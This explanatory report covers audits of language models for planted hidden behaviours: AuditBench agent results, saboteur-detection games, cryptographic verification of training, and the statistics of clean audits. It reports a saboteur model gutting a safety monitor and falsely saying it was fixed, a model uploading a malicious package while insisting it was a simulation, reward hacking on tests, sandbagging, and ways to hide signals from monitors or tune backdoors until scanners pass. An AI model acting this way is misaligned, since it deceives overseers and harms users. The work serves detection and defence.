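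The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones have since come out. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. With 16 attempts per audited model, each configuration had 896 audits.

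| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chatting.

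These averages combine easy and hard behaviours. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting with the model, because it showed them in ordinary answers. The agent often failed to draw out behaviours that depend on context, including the loyalty to Russia. The 35.5% average is therefore not a reliable estimate of an auditor's chance of finding a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

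Allowing ten guesses also inflates the success rates. An agent that always included flattery in its list would be right about all four flattery models without asking them anything. Even in a successful audit, up to nine of the ten guesses could be wrong.

### Steering, and asking an oracle

The configurations included five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the *logit lens*, which shows the words a model seems to favour partway through its computation.

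To steer a model towards honesty, the researchers subtracted its activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest answer to the same question. They then added three quarters of the difference to its activations as it answered new questions. The agent received the normal and steered answers side by side. The other kind of steering used the difference between the model's activations with a prefilled confession and with a bland opening.

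An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The auditor gives it the activations from one token and asks a question about them, hoping it will report something the audited model doesn't write. AuditBench asked the oracle five times at each token because its answers vary.

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment training. After the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations.

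Tools that read or alter activations held up no better than tools that rely on questioning the models. This is surprising because the concealment training penalised only what the models wrote. The result is evidence against these particular tools, but weaker evidence against white-box auditing in general, because small changes to a tool can make a large difference to its performance.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for a different honesty direction, built from new pairs of examples and applied in a different way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the success rate was between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. These changes turned the worst tool in the benchmark into one of the best, at least on those models. The experiment covered only the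 half of AuditBench that was easier to audit, so it does not show whether the improved tool would find a behaviour learned from demonstrations.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three causes.

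The first is that the agent made little use of some tools. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the suspect complete plain text, it never did so. When it could prefill the suspect's response, it often supplied an opening the suspect would probably have written anyway. The helper model largely solved this problem by trying many different prompts at once.

A tool can also lead the agent away from a behaviour it would have found on its own. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model being audited about a third as often as agents without them. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Petri did help agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri and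 17 without. But they found a concern with animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with Petri, down from 60 without. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

Finally, the agent sometimes saw the evidence and misinterpreted it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Another model gets more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

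When a regulator reads about a new detection tool, it matters most who interpreted the tool's output. A researcher who knows that the secret involves programming tests will see the contest feature as a hit, but an auditor who doesn't know this has to pick the feature out of a long list and guess what the model does with it. More capable agents may narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, and using Haiku 4.5 as the auditor did not test the limits of what an AI auditor can do.

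### Documents and demonstrations

How a model learned its behaviour affected the results more than most of the tools did. Averaged across all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and had the milder concealment, and 22.2% of the time on models that were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger concealment. On this harder group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

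As in the diffing experiments, models trained on documents could describe their behaviour more easily than models trained on demonstrations. Given the start of a plain text, a model trained on documents can continue it in the style of those documents. With a helper, this technique succeeded on 86.6% of attempts on these models after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.

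Demonstrations can still leave clues about the trigger. When the agent had a helper and asked a demonstration-trained model to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at Anthropic, compared the answers with those for users at other companies, and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts. None of the white-box tools had helped with this behaviour. Asking for users' messages worked because the demonstrations contained the trigger in words, so it might not work for a trigger such as a meaningless string.

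Someone who wants to plant a secret behaviour would probably train the model on demonstrations of it, because documents describing the behaviour are easier to find in the data and to extract from the model. The results for demonstration-trained models are therefore a better guide to what an auditor can do against a dishonest developer. Those for document-trained models are more relevant to behaviour that a model picks up from descriptions in its training data, such as news stories about AI.

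### Why white-box tools did better in one game

In the 2025 auditing game, white-box access seemed to determine whether auditors succeeded, but the best tools in AuditBench used only the model's inputs and outputs. The two games differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the contrast.

When a feature looked suspicious, the human teams in 2025 could search the training data for documents that activated it and read them. AuditBench's agents had no data to search, so they had to work out the behaviour from the feature alone.

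The sparse autoencoders also differed. The one in Marks's game was trained on the invented documents, so it could develop features for their content. AuditBench used a ready-made one for the original Llama, which did not have the planted behaviours. The agent received features from 50 fixed, general prompts, so if none of them triggered the behaviour, the related features might never have become active.

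The auditors differed too. Expert teams had days to discard a bad theory and start again, while each AuditBench agent stopped after 25,000 tokens. The competing black-box methods were also stronger in AuditBench, where a helper could try a hundred prompts at once.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Access to training data seems the most important, because the documents in Marks's game explained the secret and Bricken and colleagues' agents also relied on searching the data. But even in AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes made a large difference. For example, one model criticised proposals to regulate AI. In its document-trained version with the milder concealment, chat found this in 1 of 16 attempts, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14. Two of the black-box tools with a helper found it in 15.

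A newer approach trains a sparse autoencoder only on the part of a model's activations that a general map of features does not explain. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this approach on Mistral and Qwen models that promoted an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defended ancient astronomy or inserted praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster into their answers. For the dessert, the leading features were most active on phrases naming it. Across the planted behaviours, the relevant features were on average 5 to 22 times as active in answers showing the behaviour as in matched answers without it. Suppressing the features stopped the behaviour completely.

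However, the transcripts in this test already contained the behaviour, so anyone reading them would have noticed the dessert. Like the linear probe on sleeper agents, the method may be little help to an auditor who cannot trigger the behaviour.

### Games that include clean models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. The unaltered Llama also has behaviours of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might report one of these and lose the game, even though the behaviour is real.

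*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models, comparing three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotage work at Anthropic with two benign versions. The saboteurs learned from real internal coding sessions in which a model was told to cause damage. When asked during an audit to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor looked for and reported that the problem was fixed.

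The researchers used Petri with the settings of a real pre-release audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who helps run Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

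Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid that evidence. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The choice of clean models also mattered. Extra training had made the two benign versions behave worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so their average scores were close to those of two of the three saboteurs. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released model, Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. An auditor who has only one suspect model and no comparable clean model would struggle to tell whether a score is high.

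These saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit, and the paper's title limits its claim to "overt" ones. Some of the sabotage was blatant, such as deleting files. Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder when a model's sabotage looks like honest mistakes. The blue team had this difficulty in AISI's sandbagging game, which also included benign models.

### Whether the results carry over to released models

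Making test models is easier than making them realistic. Each AuditBench model was briefly trained on a single behaviour, which can leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their four training set-ups produces models most like future commercial ones, and they recommend trying every auditing tool on many kinds of test model.

Mistakes in making test models can also affect the game. After building AuditBench, the researchers found that about 11% of the examples in the stronger concealment training ended with a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The models had learned to continue past their own answers and write the user's reply. This appeared in a fifth of the transcripts the researchers scanned, almost all of them from models with the stronger training. An auditor could have known from this that someone had altered the model,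 without learning anything about the planted behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

Auditors have also used some tools from these games in real audits. Anthropic tried activation oracles, among other interpretability methods, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Nobody can score such an assessment as they can a game, but a model's later behaviour sometimes reveals what the audit missed.

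In 2025, Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could "probably catch it in all the cases where this happens", but that this might change. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the game, called finding hidden goals an open problem. A year later, Anthropic's audits missed a serious fault that nobody had planted.

Anthropic's 2026 assessment covers four cybersecurity incidents, separate from the one at AISI. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It kept writing that everything was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic says its pre-release audit had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

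Mythos 5 was not hiding a secret goal, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what it had done. The audit had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The planted behaviour in the saboteur game had been easier to find, because it had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and Petri's usual instructions were enough to trigger it.

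## Evidence from how the model was made

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 missed the model's worst fault because nobody had thought to run the test that would have revealed it. An auditor can rely less on choosing the right test by checking how the developer made the model. If the auditor can account for everything that went into training, this supports the developer's claim that no hidden behaviour was put in.

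The auditor first has to establish that the released weights came from the data and code the developer disclosed, and cryptography helps a great deal with this. Then someone has to examine that data and code for anything harmful, a task for which cryptography is very little help.

### From the training data to the released file

The table follows a model through its production. A *hash* is a short code that identifies the exact contents of a file.

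| Stage | What someone could insert | Record that could reveal it | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned documents | A list of every document, with its source and hash | Staff who run the data pipeline |
| Training code | Instructions that add hidden examples or reward a hidden behaviour | The code's version history and a hash of the code that ran | Engineers who control the code or the machines |
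| Checkpoints | Edited weights, swapped in between two saves | A log of every checkpoint and the data used since the last one | Whoever operates the computing cluster |
| Post-training | An extra round of fine-tuning, slanted ratings or a biased grader | The examples, ratings, grader code, and checkpoints from before and after | The team that runs post-training |
| Released file | A last edit to the weights | Hashes of the final checkpoint and the released file | Whoever publishes the hashes |

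A rogue employee may control only one of these stages, so records kept by other teams could expose the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where data came from, which should work well here. These measures work less well against executives, who could order staff to alter all the records. An outsider who poisons a web page doesn't need to falsify any records, because they will correctly list the page as training data.

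Post-training probably deserves the closest attention. It uses much less data than pretraining, so a few added examples make up a larger share. It can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own graded attempts rather than a fixed set of documents. An auditor would need the grader's code, the attempts and the scores.

### Publishing a hash before revealing the data

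A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

A developer can make a *commitment* to its training data by publishing a hash of the data now while keeping the data secret. If it later shows the data to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match proves that the developer has not changed the data since publishing the hash.

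With a *Merkle tree*, the developer can reveal one document at a time. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove later that a particular document was on the list, the developer reveals the document and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a billion documents, this takes 30 neighbouring hashes, and the other documents stay secret.

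The developer can also commit to each checkpoint and sign the commitment with a secret key, which makes the commitment hard to deny later. If every log entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones.

However, a signed log can be false from the start. A developer could log the hashes of a clean dataset, train on a different one, and show the auditor the clean dataset, which would match every logged hash.

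### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can repeat some of the training to check whether the logged data produced the logged checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a *training transcript*, which contains the training settings, the data in order, and checkpoints saved during training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data logged for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor repeats only some segments.

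Suppose the log has 10,000 segments and the auditor picks 200 of them, or 2%, at random. The developer must commit to the log first, or it could prepare clean records for the chosen segments. If the developer altered one segment, the auditor has a 2% chance of picking it. If it altered fifty, the chance of picking at least one is about

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer would have to alter about 150 segments before the auditor had a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. To have the same chance of catching a single altered segment, the auditor would have to re-run 95% of the log.

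Altering one segment of training may be enough to insert hidden behaviour. If a segment covers 100 training steps of 1,000 documents each, the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up 0.25% of it. All the later segments would pass, because each starts from the altered weights and is trained as reported from there. It is unclear whether poison concentrated like this would still have its effect at the end of training. An auditor could reduce the risk of missing an altered segment by re-running all of post-training, which is much shorter than pretraining, and sampling only the rest.

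An auditor who repeats an honestly reported training run won't get exactly the same model, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up over a training run. The auditor has to allow for these differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide a change.

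In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could manipulate training without exceeding the differences expected between chips. They compared *gradients*, which indicate how training would adjust each weight, and used honest re-runs on different kinds of chip to set a limit on the acceptable difference. They then tried skipping data, altering it, using less precise arithmetic, and steering the model towards chosen behaviour while staying within the limit. None of these attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-4B, the checks added 14.3% to the computation needed for post-training.

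Reusing a limit from one setup in another wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average, and 1.1% in the worst case. At the average rate, an auditor who checked 200 segments from an honest developer would have about a 10% chance of flagging at least one. A single failure should therefore lead to a closer look before any accusation.

Su and colleagues designed the system for a customer who hires another company to train a model on the customer's data. In an audit of a developer, the developer supplies the data, so a re-run would pass even if the declared dataset contained the poison. The method also covers only changes that show up in gradients, not attacks on the optimiser's internal state, the running record that training uses to adjust the weights.

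### Logging every step

The earlier paper *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check what a model was trained on that need less computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so an auditor can test a checkpoint on the documents that the developer says were used recently. The developer must also commit to the random seed used in training, so that a convenient one can't be chosen afterwards.

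Evidence from how a model was made is better at confirming that the declared documents were used than at showing that no others were. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all the expected signs of having trained on the declared data even if someone added poisoned data. Their system logs a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, links the entries in a signed chain, and re-runs 1% of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, it slowed training of the largest model by at most 19%.

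It detected harmful amounts of added, removed or substituted data almost every time, but the researchers had spread the changes evenly over the run. If 250 poisoned documents each fell in a different step, re-running 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the developer put them all in five steps, the chance would be 5%.

The fast version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this program. That may be reasonable for their main purpose, making published research easier to trust, but it is a strong assumption about a large company with a secret to protect.

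### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a specified computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove to an auditor that it trained a model on the data it committed to, while keeping the data and the weights private.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that proves single steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. This slowdown might be acceptable for a sensitive fine-tuning run, but not for pretraining.

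*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a committed dataset and a stated data policy, but warns that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Even a valid proof would not rule out hidden behaviour if the training data contained poisoned examples.

Proving a test result takes less computation than proving the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how the checkpoint scored on them. The developer cannot adjust the model after seeing the test or swap in a better one. But the test only checks outputs on the chosen texts, so it can miss a backdoor.

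Nobody has proved the full pretraining of a large language model in this way. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to do it in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout training, and the auditor would pick some of them for the developer to prove. The paper estimates that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

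| Method | What a pass supports | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file has not changed since the developer committed to it | Very low | Works at any size |
| Re-running sampled segments | The sampled post-training matches the declared data and code, within a tolerance | 14.3% more computing | 4 billion parameters |
| Logging every step and re-running 1% | The training followed the log, apart from changes the sampling may miss | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion |
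| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | A particular step used the committed data and weights | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The committed model got that score | 131 seconds for a 512-token text | 13 billion, main operations only |
| Sampled proofs of pretraining | The sampled steps followed the committed procedure | An estimated 2–10% of the training budget, before the cost of the proofs | None, though the estimate is for 405 billion |

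Secure enclaves are a faster alternative. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner. It then produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, of which program it ran. An attestation could show that the declared training code processed the committed data, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in such hardware can still be attacked from the machine around them.

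### An independent witness

Most of these records come from the developer's own machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened. They therefore propose that the auditor install taps on the network cables between machines. The taps would hash the traffic during training, and the developer's records would later have to match those hashes. The taps could not capture traffic between chips inside a single machine.

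*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, to record hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, which would make it harder to train a second, undeclared model there and smuggle it out. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

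### Whether customers get the audited model

An audit covers only the model that was audited, so customers need to check that they received the same one. With open weights, a customer can hash the downloaded files and compare the results with the hashes in the auditor's report. Matching hashes show that the files are identical. A mismatch may be harmless, because converting or quantising a model also changes its hash, but the new version still needs its own check.

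A customer who uses an API never sees the model's weights, so the vendor could save money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantised model than the one it advertises, or replace the audited model with a backdoored one. The auditor can record the model's answers to a set of prompts and check later whether the API still gives similar ones. In a stronger version, called *activation fingerprinting*, the vendor sends a short summary of the model's activations with each answer, and someone who has the audited weights recomputes it to check that it matches.

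Xia and colleagues say that activation fingerprints take little compute but give only statistical evidence. The fingerprints should be good at detecting a much smaller model served in place of the audited one, but a backdoored copy of the audited model is harder to detect. Testing through the auditor's own account also doesn't show which model the vendor serves to other customers.

A zero-knowledge proof attached to each answer would solve both problems by showing that the committed weights produced that answer. These proofs are getting faster. One system that Xia and colleagues list needs almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a 2,048-token text. Another, from a commercial vendor, handles 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single high-end chip. An enclave could attest to the weights it loaded with less computation, but the customer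 would have to trust the hardware.

The proof or attestation also has to cover any instructions the vendor adds before the customer's message. Otherwise, the vendor could run the audited model and still tell it to favour someone.

### ServeGuard: proving one narrow property

A developer can also build a model so that one kind of hidden behaviour is impossible, then prove that it did so. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for *adapters*, small additions that people train and share for use with a public base model. The publisher wants to keep part of the adapter secret, and the user wants to know that it can't carry a signal past the safety monitor.

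A monitor of this kind measures only certain directions in the model's activations. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a monitor that tracks what one attention head attends to misses 640 of the 768 dimensions. An adapter could respond to a signal in those dimensions without the monitor detecting it. Looking for adapters that use the unmonitored dimensions doesn't help, because an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its strength there and a random one had 91%.

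Dahlem and Vieira therefore restrict what an adapter can read. If the matrix M describes what the monitor sees and A describes what the adapter reads, the publisher has to build the adapter so that

A = C × M

for some matrix C. Anything that M turns into zero, A must then turn into zero as well. For example, suppose the monitor sees only the first of two numbers, so M = [1 0]. An adapter with A = [3 0] passes, with C = 3. An adapter with A = [3 2] fails, because it also reads the second number and no C can produce the 2. The publisher proves the equation in zero knowledge without revealing A or C.

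The proof takes little compute because it covers one small equation, not a whole training run. Certifying adapters for all twelve layers of GPT-2 took 555 seconds, and checking the certificates took 4.1 seconds. In training tests on a model with half a billion parameters, restricted adapters kept 98–99% of the usual improvement even when the monitor had access to only a quarter of the dimensions.

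The certificate leaves a great deal uncertified:

- **Triggers the monitor can see.** The researchers built an adapter that passed every check and still reacted seven times as strongly to a trigger prompt as to other prompts. An operator would have to recognise the trigger in what the monitor shows.
- **The choice of monitor.** The proof takes the monitor as given and doesn't show that it watches anything relevant to safety.
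- **The base model.** The certificate covers only what the adapter adds. The base model must be public, and any backdoor already in it remains.
- **Other parts of the adapter.** The proof covers changes to the *value* part of attention, which determines what information a layer reads. It doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the network or in layers without a certificate.
- **More complicated attacks.** Nonlinear attacks, attacks that combine several components, and attacks that work through data are all outside its scope.
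- **The running system.** A check at loading time ties the certificate to the adapter file, but nothing proves that the server then runs that file.

Dahlem and Vieira list the behaviour of the served model as "not certified". Their certificate rules out one route for a hidden signal, but it does not prove that an adapter has no backdoor.

### What clean records leave open

If a developer unknowingly collects a poisoned web page, the records will be correct, the hashes will match and the re-runs will pass, but the model will still have a backdoor. Someone has to recognise the poison, as an AI reader sometimes did in the secret loyalty study. Once someone finds a poisoned page, developers can use the records to check which of their models trained on it.

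Good records also can't rule out a disposition that arose during training without anyone planting it. Re-running the training would reproduce the disposition. The records might help researchers find which stage caused it, but only after they had noticed the behaviour.

Developers also have reasons to keep their data and methods private. Training data may contain personal information or material they had no clear right to use, and the training procedure is a trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs only partly solve this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally hide the data but not the training procedure. The design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's architecture secret too, but nobody has built it yet.

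A developer could also let an auditor's program read the data somewhere the data can't leak from. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor inside a secure enclave, and its designers checked the protocol against a developer who presents both a clean and a malicious version of the same file. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes examining random samples of the committed records in a facility with no outside network connection. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated a form of private checking in which the parties can inspect each other's code.

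All of these methods work best when the developer starts keeping records before training. A developer that kept no records could write a plausible log afterwards, but an auditor would have little reason to trust it.

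## How much a clean audit should raise confidence

How much a clean audit should lower suspicion depends on the method's detection rate and false positive rate, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Let s be the auditor's prior suspicion, meaning the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let d be the method's detection rate and f its false positive rate. After a clean result, the suspicion becomes

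s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

and after an alarm it becomes

s·d / [s·d + (1 − s)·f]

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's scanner, which searches a model's memorised text for triggers, flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 models, 200 of which have a backdoor. At those rates, the scanner would miss about 24 of the 200 and pass all 800 clean models. A clean scan would therefore lower the probability that a model has a backdoor from 20% to about 3% (24 of 824).

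If the real attacker's backdoors are unlike the ones in the experiment, the detection rate could be much lower. If it were 30%, the scanner would miss 140 of the 200 backdoored models, and a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor only to about 15%.

| Suspicion before the scan | After a clean scan, if the detection rate is 88% | After a clean scan, if the detection rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
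| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% | 41% |

How much to suspect a developer before an audit is a judgement, and a loyal customer and a rival government will judge differently. The auditor doesn't have to settle this. If the audit report gives the detection rate and the false positive rate, each reader can start from their own suspicion and work out how much a clean result should lower it.

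The scanner raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be about 21%. At that rate, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion to about 4% instead of 3%, which is a small difference. The false positive rate matters far more when the scanner raises an alarm. If 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, the scanner flags about 9 of them and about 204 of the 990 clean models, so an alarm raises a 1% suspicion only to about 4%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, makes the same point about essays. It calculates that with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written if one essay in 100 is, and a 95% chance if half of them are.

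A high detection rate is therefore uninformative without the false positive rate. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people judged records of research projects, some of which an expert had sabotaged. If auditors flagged every project they thought at least 30% likely to be sabotaged, they would catch 82% of the sabotaged projects but also flag 73% of the honest ones. A clean verdict would then lower a 50% suspicion of sabotage only to 40%. Raising the threshold to 54% would reduce the detection rate to 51% and the false positive rate to 31%, but a clean verdict would lower suspicion by almost the same amount. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends that auditors report the two rates "together or not at all".

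### What the detection rate was measured on

Even for the backdoor in Microsoft's experiment, 88% is an estimate. If the 41 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 95%. But they came from only seven original models, and related models tend to pass or fail together.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had to correct for a similar problem. They planted flaws in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and a language model audited each one three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Treating the audits as independent would put the lower confidence limit at about 88%, but allowing for the repeats brings it down to 80%. The correction replaces the number of tests, n, with

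effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of tests in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Microsoft's 41 models make seven groups of about six. If ρ were 0.5, which is only a guess, they would be worth about 12 independent models, and the interval would widen to between 60% and 97%. At 60%, a clean scan lowers a 20% suspicion to 9%.

Testing more models with the same backdoor would narrow this interval but would provide no evidence about other backdoors. For example, extracting memorised text revealed far less about Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, which is triggered by a kind of user rather than a phrase.

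A clean result on a sandbagging check is stronger evidence against some kinds of sandbagging than others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for unusual patterns in a model's answers, with the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models. The check flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging, probably because a uniform sandbagger looks like an ordinary model with a different score. If someone initially put the probability of sandbagging at 20%, a clean result would lower it to about 2% for targeted sandbagging and 19% for uniform sandbagging.

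How researchers plant a behaviour also affects audit results, since auditing agents did more than twice as well on the easiest group of models in AuditBench as on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and those 12 all had the milder concealment training. This may have made the tools look better on the easier models.

An auditor usually doesn't know which kind of hidden behaviour to expect. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of one at 20%, split equally between fixed-phrase backdoors, which a scan finds 88% of the time, and secret loyalties, which it finds 10% of the time. A clean scan lowers the total to about 11%, and nearly nine tenths of that is the chance of a secret loyalty. Repeating the scan would hardly help, so the auditor should next use a method that is better at finding loyalties.

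All these calculations treat the detection rate as fixed. That is roughly true of a medical test, but an attacker can study a backdoor scanner and keep changing the model until it passes. If each version of a backdoored model had an independent 12% chance of passing Microsoft's scanner, a developer who could run the scanner in private would need about eight versions, on average, to get one that passed. A clean scan of the released version would then be no evidence against a backdoor, because the developer would have released only a version that passed.

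### Combining tests

Suppose two tests each miss half of all backdoors. If their failures are independent, the second test catches half of what the first one missed, and 25% of backdoors get past both. Two clean results would lower an estimated 20% chance of a backdoor to about 6%, assuming no false alarms.

If the tests tend to miss the same backdoors, the second adds less. For two tests with the same miss rate p, Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula becomes

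probability that both miss = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 50%, both tests miss 25% of backdoors if ρ is 0, 37.5% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 1.

Shared assumptions are one cause of this correlation. Suppose 30% of attackers use a trigger defined by meaning, and both tests search only for fixed phrases. Each test misses all of those backdoors and two sevenths of the others, which makes 50% in total. Together they miss

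0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)² ≈ 36%

Ten such tests would still miss just over 30% of backdoors, whereas ten independent tests would miss 0.1%. Adding one test that caught half of the meaning-based backdoors would reduce the share missed by more than any number of extra tests for fixed phrases.

Correlated failures are common. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson where 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. They also cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. Those judges were rating text, so a panel of AI auditors might do better or worse.

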